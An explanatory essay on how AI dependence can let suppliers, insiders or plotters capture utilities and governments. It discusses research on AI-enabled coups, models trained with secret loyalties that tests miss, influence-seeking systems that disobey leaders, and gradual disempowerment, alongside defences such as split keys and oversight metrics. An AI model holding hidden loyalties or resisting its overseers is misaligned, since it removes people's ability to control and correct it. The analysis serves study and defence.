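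A change of ownership can also lead a supplier to cancel its contract. In August 2026 SpaceX bought Cursor, a tool that helps programmers write code with a choice of AI models. Cursor's contract with OpenAI gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of control. On 28 August, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it would cancel, with a proposed cut-off on 12 November, and would not provide future models in the meantime. It said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service, because other Elon Musk companies had broken theirs.

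OpenAI extended Cursor's access when the cut-off date arrived, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, according to a Reuters report in The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). Cursor, now called Grok Build, will get OpenAI's newest models in return for stronger protections on their use. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* notes that OpenAI did not explain the reversal.

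Cursor was much better placed to respond than Nayara. It had 76 days' notice, it already offered models from other companies, and its owner was a large enough partner to negotiate. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) notes that programmers could also have kept using supported OpenAI models inside Cursor through their own accounts. A waterworks with one supplier and a model fitted to its own river would have few of these advantages. It might have to operate manually while it looked for a replacement.

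Microsoft suspended one of its own services, and OpenAI announced a cut-off that it didn't carry out, so neither company captured its customer. But a government that can give orders to a supplier has some control over everyone who depends on that supplier, including utilities abroad. This power can also be useful. If an armed group seized a waterworks, the lawful government might be glad that the supplier could withhold updates from the group.

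### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed an AI system called Diella "minister of state for artificial intelligence". It had started as a chatbot that helped people use the government's online services. Rama gave it a role in public procurement, a persistent source of corruption in Albania. A video for parliament presented it as free of personal ambitions and interests.

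The people who run Diella can have interests even if the software has none. ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción* (2026) reports that prosecutors have charged the director of AKSHI, the state agency that developed and manages Diella, and that she is under house arrest. They allege that the agency's managers took bribes to rig tenders for a criminal group, which won contracts worth tens of millions of euros. Two technology businessmen also face charges. 24 Orë's *Diella”, ministrja virtuale kundër korrupsionit, u krijua nga një agjenci nën hetim*, which summarises work by the investigative network OCCRP, notes that no court has convicted anyone.

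Diella is not a known case of capture, because there is no sign that anyone used it to rig a tender, and the contract to develop it isn't among the suspect ones. It may not yet be able to influence a tender, since the head of the procurement agency told the reporting network BIRN in September 2026 that the project was still in development and that the technical specifications were only just finished. Even so, the charges show why an insider would be a serious threat to such a system.

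An insider wouldn't need to understand the model. Suppose the system scores two bids for a road. Bid A costs €10 million and gets 70 points out of 100 for quality, while bid B costs €12 million and gets 90. For price, the cheaper bid gets 100 points and the other gets 10/12 of that, or about 83.

If price counts for 60% of the score:

A = 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 70 = 88

B = 0.6 × 83.3 + 0.4 × 90 = 86

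If price counts for 50%:

A = 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 70 = 85

B = 0.5 × 83.3 + 0.5 × 90 = 86.7

Someone who has seen the bids and can change one weight can therefore give B the contract, for €2 million more. Either weight would look reasonable to an auditor. The defence is to set the weights publicly before the bids arrive and keep a record the agency can't alter.

Opposition members of parliament challenged the decrees behind Diella's appointment, and on 8 October 2026 the Constitutional Court rejected the challenge, partly because the members lacked standing. Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026) reports that the court also said the use of AI cannot create, transfer or replace public powers or accountability. The appointment therefore gives Diella no powers of its own, and a person must still answer for its decisions,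 but the government never named who would be legally responsible.

### The argument about coups

A corrupt official rigging a tender by hand needs colleagues to keep quiet, and someone who wants to take over a country needs far more help. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025) that advanced AI could remove this need for help. Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought institute, discusses the paper in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

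Their argument starts from the fact that even a dictator can't do everything himself. Soldiers have to follow his orders, officials have to process them and engineers have to keep the power on, and any of them may refuse, stall or tell a journalist. If AI systems can do their jobs, he no longer needs their consent. The paper identifies three risk factors.

The first risk factor is that an institution's leaders could make its AI workforce loyal to them personally. Employees normally have some loyalty to the law or their profession, but software could obey only the person at the top. The second is secret loyalty. Someone with access to a model's training could make it serve them in ways that tests don't reveal, and every organisation that used the model would then have the same hidden loyalty in its systems. The third is exclusive access, where a few people in a company or government can use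 much better AI than anyone else for planning, persuasion or hacking.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar focus mostly on future systems that outperform human experts, and on plots rather than a gradual, unplanned loss of human influence. Their point about staff already applies to ordinary services on a smaller scale. A director who wants to deprive one district of water in a manually operated network needs a planner to change the schedule, crews to close valves and control-room staff to ignore the complaints. If the network is automated, she may need only one administrator to change one number.

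### Ten managers or one administrator

Suppose an improper order needs the cooperation of ten managers, each with an 80% chance of complying. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten comply is 0.8^10, or about 11%. If the order needs only one administrator, who is as likely to comply as each manager, the chance is 80%.

People rarely decide independently, though. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argued in *Seizing Power* (2014) that soldiers in a coup try to guess which side will win and join it, so plotters work hard to look as if they have already won. Managers at a utility may watch each other in the same way. Suppose that half the time they all think resistance is hopeless, and each complies with a probability of 0.98. The other half of the time they all think the order will fail, and each complies with a probability of 0.62. Each manager still complies 80% of the time,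 but all ten now comply together about 41% of the time.

The director may also need only eight of the ten if she can work around any two who refuse.

| Who has to comply | Chance that the order goes through |
|---|---|
| All ten managers, deciding independently | 11% |
| All ten managers, influenced by the same mood | 41% |
| Any eight of the ten, deciding independently | 68% |
| One administrator | 80% |
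| Nobody, because the director has the password herself | 100% |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a large staff may protect people much less than the first row suggests. Automation makes little difference if the managers all follow each other and the director can replace those who refuse. It makes the most difference where staff come from separate organisations or professions and one refusal can stop the order.

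Staff can also obstruct a legitimate leader. If each of the ten managers independently carries out a lawful but unpopular order 95% of the time, all ten do so only about 60% of the time. Any one of ten traffic engineers could, for example, stop a new mayor from restricting cars, even if she was elected on a promise to do so.

There are other reasons to doubt the argument. Much of a city's work is still physical, and a person who has to close a valve or guard a building can refuse. Software also records orders that a corrupt director might otherwise give by telephone, although this helps only if she can't delete the logs. A plotter who replaced his staff with AI would have few people left to check whether it was obeying him, a considerable risk for him and everyone else. No one is known to have carried out such a coup. In 2021 Myanmar's army reportedly used soldiers to watch the cameras, and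 the Taliban had to threaten technicians. These cases support the claim that cooperation matters, but they also show that the systems had not removed the need for it.

### Keys, escrow and successors

The simplest protection is to split the credentials, so that no single person can change a target, a safety limit or the model itself. Suppose each key holder has a 20% chance of giving in to a bribe or a threat. If one key is enough, the captor succeeds 20% of the time. If a change needs any two of three keys, he succeeds about 10% of the time, and if it needs both of two keys, 4%. But key holders are sometimes ill or on holiday. If each is unreachable 10% of the time, the utility can't make an urgent change about 3% of the time with two keys out of three, and 19% of the time with two out of two.

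These figures also assume independence, but soldiers could threaten three key holders in the same building at once. A utility would do better to give one key to its regulator and another to a neighbouring utility. The operator on shift should still be able to stop the system without anyone else's approval, since a mistaken stop is usually easier to fix than a captured target, provided the fallback works.

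Escrow protects a utility that loses its supplier. An independent firm keeps a copy of the model, its settings and the instructions for running it, and gives them to the utility if the supplier goes bankrupt or withdraws. The copy has to be current and able to run on the utility's own machines, and somebody on the staff has to know how to use it. The escrow firm should also be in a country whose laws would let it release the copy. A firm in the European Union would probably have had the same difficulty with Nayara as Microsoft did. The developers of the most advanced language models are unlikely to let a waterworks keep a copy of one, so a utility that uses AI agents needs a second supplier instead.

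A rule of succession determines who takes over the credentials when a board resigns or an official is arrested. It should list several people in order, since the first may be unavailable, and limit what a temporary holder can do. For example, that person could keep the water safe and pay the staff, but not change which districts lose pressure first. The old credentials should expire on the day the office changes hands. Only the right to *change* the system should expire automatically, because residents would lose water if the pumps stopped whenever a board seat was empty.

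When two rivals both claim to be the lawful successor, succession rules can't settle which one controls the system, so the supplier has to decide whose instructions to accept. A better contract would name a court or regulator whose decision the supplier must follow, and would freeze the system's targets and limits until that body rules.

### When to delete

A deletion plan suits records better than services. One difficulty, shown by the handheld devices in Afghanistan, is that nobody can remotely wipe a machine that is offline in an enemy's hands. Timing is also difficult, because deleting a payroll too early leaves soldiers unpaid, which may hasten the government's collapse, but a week's delay is too long. If the United States did remove the payroll servers before Kabul fell, it got the timing about right, but few governments have an ally able to do that.

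Collecting less data avoids the problem. Several Afghans had already realized this. Five of the judges Human Rights Watch interviewed had not given their real profession when they registered for identity cards, and a deputy commander had registered as a farmer. Staff in the identity card system's seven regional offices could look up only people from their own region. But staff in Kabul with the right permissions could look up everyone, so this limit was of little use once the capital fell.

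An official who expects to go on trial may also want a deletion plan, as a way to destroy evidence. A procurement agency under investigation should not be able to justify erasing its bids and scores as a precaution. The plan should therefore cover personal details that could endanger people, while a court or another independent body keeps sealed copies of the records investigators may need.

### Who decides what is unlawful?

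Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also want developers to build AI systems that refuse to help with a coup. This would restore some of the protection lost when automation replaces people who could refuse orders. Software might even refuse more reliably than a manager who is frightened by threats to their family. For a utility, a refusal could be as simple as a fixed limit that prevents any command from cutting off a district's water for more than a few hours.

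A broader instruction, such as "refuse unlawful orders", is much harder to define. After a coup, a system that follows the law as published will obey the new rulers' decrees. If it instead follows the law as it stood before the coup, it would also reject reforms by a properly elected government. If the supplier decides which orders are lawful, a private company, probably a foreign one, can overrule a city. Courts are the natural choice to decide this, but they are slow and may not settle the question. Albania's Constitutional Court took about a year to close the case about Diella, and it did not rule on the substance.

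The order itself also gives the software little evidence of why it was issued. During a drought, a command to reduce water pressure in the eastern districts may be fair rationing or punishment for how residents voted. Someone who has seized control of the system can also falsely report a burst main to justify the command.

A short list of forbidden actions would therefore be more workable than requiring the system to judge whether each order is legal. An elected council could write the list in public. It could forbid leaving a district below the minimum pressure while others have normal supply, using billing records to find people, and changing the safety limits without approval from two key holders. If an order requires a forbidden action, the system should refuse it, keep the service running as before and notify people outside the utility. A genuine emergency could justify an exception,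 but a second key holder would have to approve it.

Anyone with update rights could remove such a list by installing a new version. The keys that protect the pressure targets must therefore also protect software updates, and the regulator should be able to check that the running version is the one the council approved.

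## Could authority pass to the systems without anyone deciding it?

Split keys and lists of forbidden actions protect a utility from people who try to seize its systems, but they do little to stop the rightful owner from handing over control gradually, because authorized people approve each change. Some researchers think whole societies could lose control this way.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

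*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues in roughly six steps that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and government even if there is no coup and no AI system tries to take power.

1. Institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because the institutions can't operate without them. A state needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a company needs workers and customers.
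2. As AI systems take over the work, institutions need people less. A strike has little force if software can do the strikers' jobs.
3. Competition punishes anyone who keeps slower human control. A firm that checks every decision falls behind a rival that doesn't, and countries face similar pressure from each other.
4. Each handover makes sense to the person who approves it, so the process needs no plot and no plan.
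5. Losses in one area weaken the defences in others. Companies that profit from automation can lobby against limits on it, for example.
6. Eventually people can't take control back, even if they still hold elections and shareholder meetings.

People might still be richer than they are today but have little say over what the economy produces. In the worst case, businesses run by AI would outbid them for land and energy, and people would struggle to meet their basic needs.

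The first step has the most evidence. Kulveit and colleagues point out that about 60% of American national income has gone to workers for over a century, and that consumers account for about 70% of spending. They also cite research finding that states funded by oil depend less on taxpayers and tend to be less answerable to them. This effect isn't automatic, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

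The later steps are predictions, and the third applies more to some organizations than to others. A shop competes for customers every day, but a waterworks usually has no rival. The pressure on it to automate comes from tight budgets, or from a regulator who compares its costs with those of other utilities.

### Two earlier versions

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described a similar decline in *What failure looks like* (2019). He argues that machine learning is best at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, which may differ from what people want. For example, police can reduce reported crime by preventing crime or by discouraging reports. In his scenario, people at first notice such problems and choose better measures, but eventually the systems become too complicated for anyone to correct without more automation.

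Christiano explains how an institution can fail people while its figures improve. He also warns that training may produce systems that seek influence. These would be hard to weed out, because performing well in training is a good way to gain influence. Leaders might then find that an automated army or bureaucracy doesn't carry out their orders. Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on systems seeking influence, and it applies even if they follow instructions.

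In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), AI researcher Andrew Critch describes a scenario in which firms automate their management to keep up with competitors, then trade mostly with other automated firms, forming what he calls a "production web". Their goods are so cheap that nobody can easily prove harm in court, and their boards can no longer tell whose interests they serve. Eventually the firms use up resources that people need to survive.

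Critch tells several versions, which differ in whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first and whether banks adapt, but they all end the same way. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Fixing or closing one company would therefore achieve little, and governments would have to reduce the competitive pressure on all companies.

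### One chain in a waterworks

Suppose a model recommends a coagulant dose every five minutes, or 105,120 times a year. An operator must approve each dose and changes one in 1,000, or about 105 a year. Her manager decides her time is better spent elsewhere and makes approval the default, so a dose takes effect unless she objects.

The utility also employs ten people, at €60,000 a year each and €600,000 in total, mainly because they can run the plant by hand. Its old pipes need replacing, so it leaves these jobs unfilled when people leave and spends the money on the pipes. Some years later, nobody on shift has ever dosed chemicals by hand during a flood.

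Then the supplier doubles its price, and the director considers going back. If training takes 18 months, ten new operators will cost €900,000 in wages over that time. That is a year and a half of the earlier savings, so the utility can probably afford it. But the operators can't be ready tomorrow, so in an emergency the utility has to keep the model running. The wait could be longer if other utilities have made the same cuts, because few experienced operators will be left to hire or to teach new ones. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop learning the skills for a job once they think it has no future, even before it is automated.

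The evidence for this chain gets weaker towards the end.

| Link | Evidence | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Advice becomes default approval | Google's cooling operators found it too much work to carry out each recommendation, and the software later took direct control | Documented at one company |
| Reviewers are cut | Many of Amazon's vendor managers moved to other jobs, but K-water's Hwaseong plant still has shift teams | Partly documented, and not inevitable |
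| Skills lapse | Bainbridge's argument about industrial operators | Plausible, but the speed is uncertain |
| Reversal becomes too costly | Amsterdam's caseworkers went back to screening applications, but after only a short pilot | Conjecture for utilities |
| The loss becomes permanent | None from the cases described so far | Conjecture |

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes much the same sequence in government, in which officials delegate because human deliberation looks slow, people lose the ability to challenge the systems, and the loss becomes irreversible. This is a causal argument, and any step in it could fail to happen. For example, the manager at the waterworks could keep three of the ten operators and have them train others.

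### Could people take control back?

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the paper on AI-enabled coups, responded to Kulveit and colleagues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He accepts that automation could leave most people with little power, but doubts that everyone would lose it. Even if nobody earned wages, some people would still own companies and shares, and AI systems could invest the income for them. Governments could tax anything the AI systems earned. Power would then be concentrated among owners and officials, which is bad but different from no human having any.

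He guesses that total disempowerment when AI systems do what people intend is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI systems that don't. He calls these notes rough, so the number is only an indication of his view.

Defenders of the argument reply that legal power can outlast real power. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, but he doesn't set them or decide how to spend them. The example is awkward because English kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolution, which were obvious to everyone. Kulveit and colleagues mention a less obvious shift, in which English landowners lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting from a strong position. In both cases the power went to other people, so neither example shows that it could end up with no one.

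Owners can still lose the practical ability to use their legal power. A city council can vote to switch off the model that doses its water, but the vote doesn't help much until somebody can do the dosing without it.

Davidson also argues that a slow problem leaves time to understand it and respond. The welfare cases suggest that this depends on whether anyone checks for the problem. Amsterdam tested its model for bias and stopped the pilot within months, but Rotterdam used a biased model for about four years. Kulveit and colleagues worry that the loss of influence may be hard to recognise and may damage the means of correcting it. Competition also makes reversal harder, because a firm that brings back human checks may lose business. A waterworks without rivals can bring them back more easily than most companies can.

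Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the argument includes only feedback that makes the problem worse. In practice people protest, organise and pass laws, as California did when it restricted automated dismissals. They also respond to what they *expect* AI to do. Customers who expect a sound bank to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money, and residents might likewise force a city to switch off a good dosing model after an accident elsewhere.

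This criticism is a little unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do discuss regulation and redistribution. They argue that such remedies can shift the problem elsewhere. For example, if the state pays everyone an income from taxes on AI, people depend more on the state while it depends less on them. Jedlička is probably right, though, that the decline would not be smooth. But a backlash wouldn't necessarily restore control. Residents could win their campaign against the dosing model when the utility no longer has anyone who can do the dosing.

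### Would aligned systems prevent it?

Researchers call an AI system aligned if it does what the people it serves intend. Davidson argues that handing decisions to aligned systems could be very good and could increase people's effective control. A waterworks could use such a system to check every dose, explain the reasons and warn the director that her operators are out of practice. The argument deserves serious consideration because people often perform poorly as supervisors.

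Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions as a whole could drift away from what people want even if every AI system followed its own operator's instructions. Suppose a company's board reviews the decisions of its AI chief executive every week. Its rivals drop such reviews and move faster, so the board tells the AI to stop consulting it. The AI obeys, and the board now knows less about its own company. An honest AI could warn the board, but it couldn't make the rivals slow down.

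Davidson thinks the rivals could reach an agreement. There are only a few leading AI companies and countries, and they deal with each other repeatedly, so one that cheats today risks losing cooperation later. Such an agreement is more plausible among a handful of AI companies than among thousands of ordinary firms.

Davidson also complains that Kulveit and colleagues never explain concretely how the people at the top would lose power, so he tries to construct a case himself. In his scenario, about 20 leading AI companies compete across several rival blocs, and firms gain an advantage from AI that is only partly aligned. People come to believe that letting the AI pursue its own aims is fine, because this belief justifies what they are already doing. Those who object use less AI and own a shrinking share of the economy. Davidson found the scenario more convincing than he had expected, but it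 depends on the conjecture that most people's values would change in the same direction.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. By this standard, the waterworks has not permanently lost control, because 18 months of training would restore it.

Many such losses could still add up. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), humanity has been resilient because its many parts tended to fail in different ways, and it could lose control through many small, often rational delegations. If every waterworks in a country used the same supplier's model and had let its operators go, one fault could leave them all looking for staff in the same week. That would be a national emergency, but far from a permanent loss of control. The argument is much stronger as a warning that people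 could lose the ability to respond quickly than as a forecast that they will never regain control.

### What could be measured

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, how much the systems spend without supervision, and how complex laws have become. They don't say what level of any of these would be dangerous. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that, at least for military systems, gradual disempowerment still needs a formal framework to define it clearly, and suggests long-term studies to detect disempowerment early.

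A utility can start with simpler measurements, though each can mislead.

| Indicator | How to measure it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Share of the system's decisions that staff change | It falls when the software improves, but also when staff stop checking |
| Decisions reviewed | Share that a person examines before they take effect | A quick click may count as a review |
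| Faults caught | Share of planted faults that staff stop in a simulator | Staff may be more alert during a test |
| Time to restore manual control | Time from switching the system off until staff can supply safe water without it | The utility may choose an easy day or bring in its best people |

The indicators are more informative together. If operators review a random 10% of decisions and catch 30% of the faults in them, they stop only 3% of all faults. A utility that reported only the 10% review rate would make its oversight look better than it is.

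Good results can also hide growing dependence. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models a person who takes advice from an AI system, and compares what they could have achieved alone at the start with what they achieve with the advice. It also tracks what they could still secure if they ignored the advice. In the model, this falls as they become more compliant, even if their goals stay the same.

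The same distinction applies to a water plant. Suppose staff met the water-clarity target in 95% of hours before the software arrived. The plant now meets it in 99% of hours with the software, but in only 80% during manual drills. Its results have improved by 4 percentage points, while its performance without the software has fallen by 15. If last year's drill scored 82%, a manager who compares only the last two years will see a drop of just 2 points, so the utility should keep the original 95% as its baseline.

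The reservoirs in the earlier example hold enough water for six hours, so operators have at most that long to restore manual control. If the drill takes four hours one year and five and a half a few years later, the utility should start training operators while it still has someone who can teach them.
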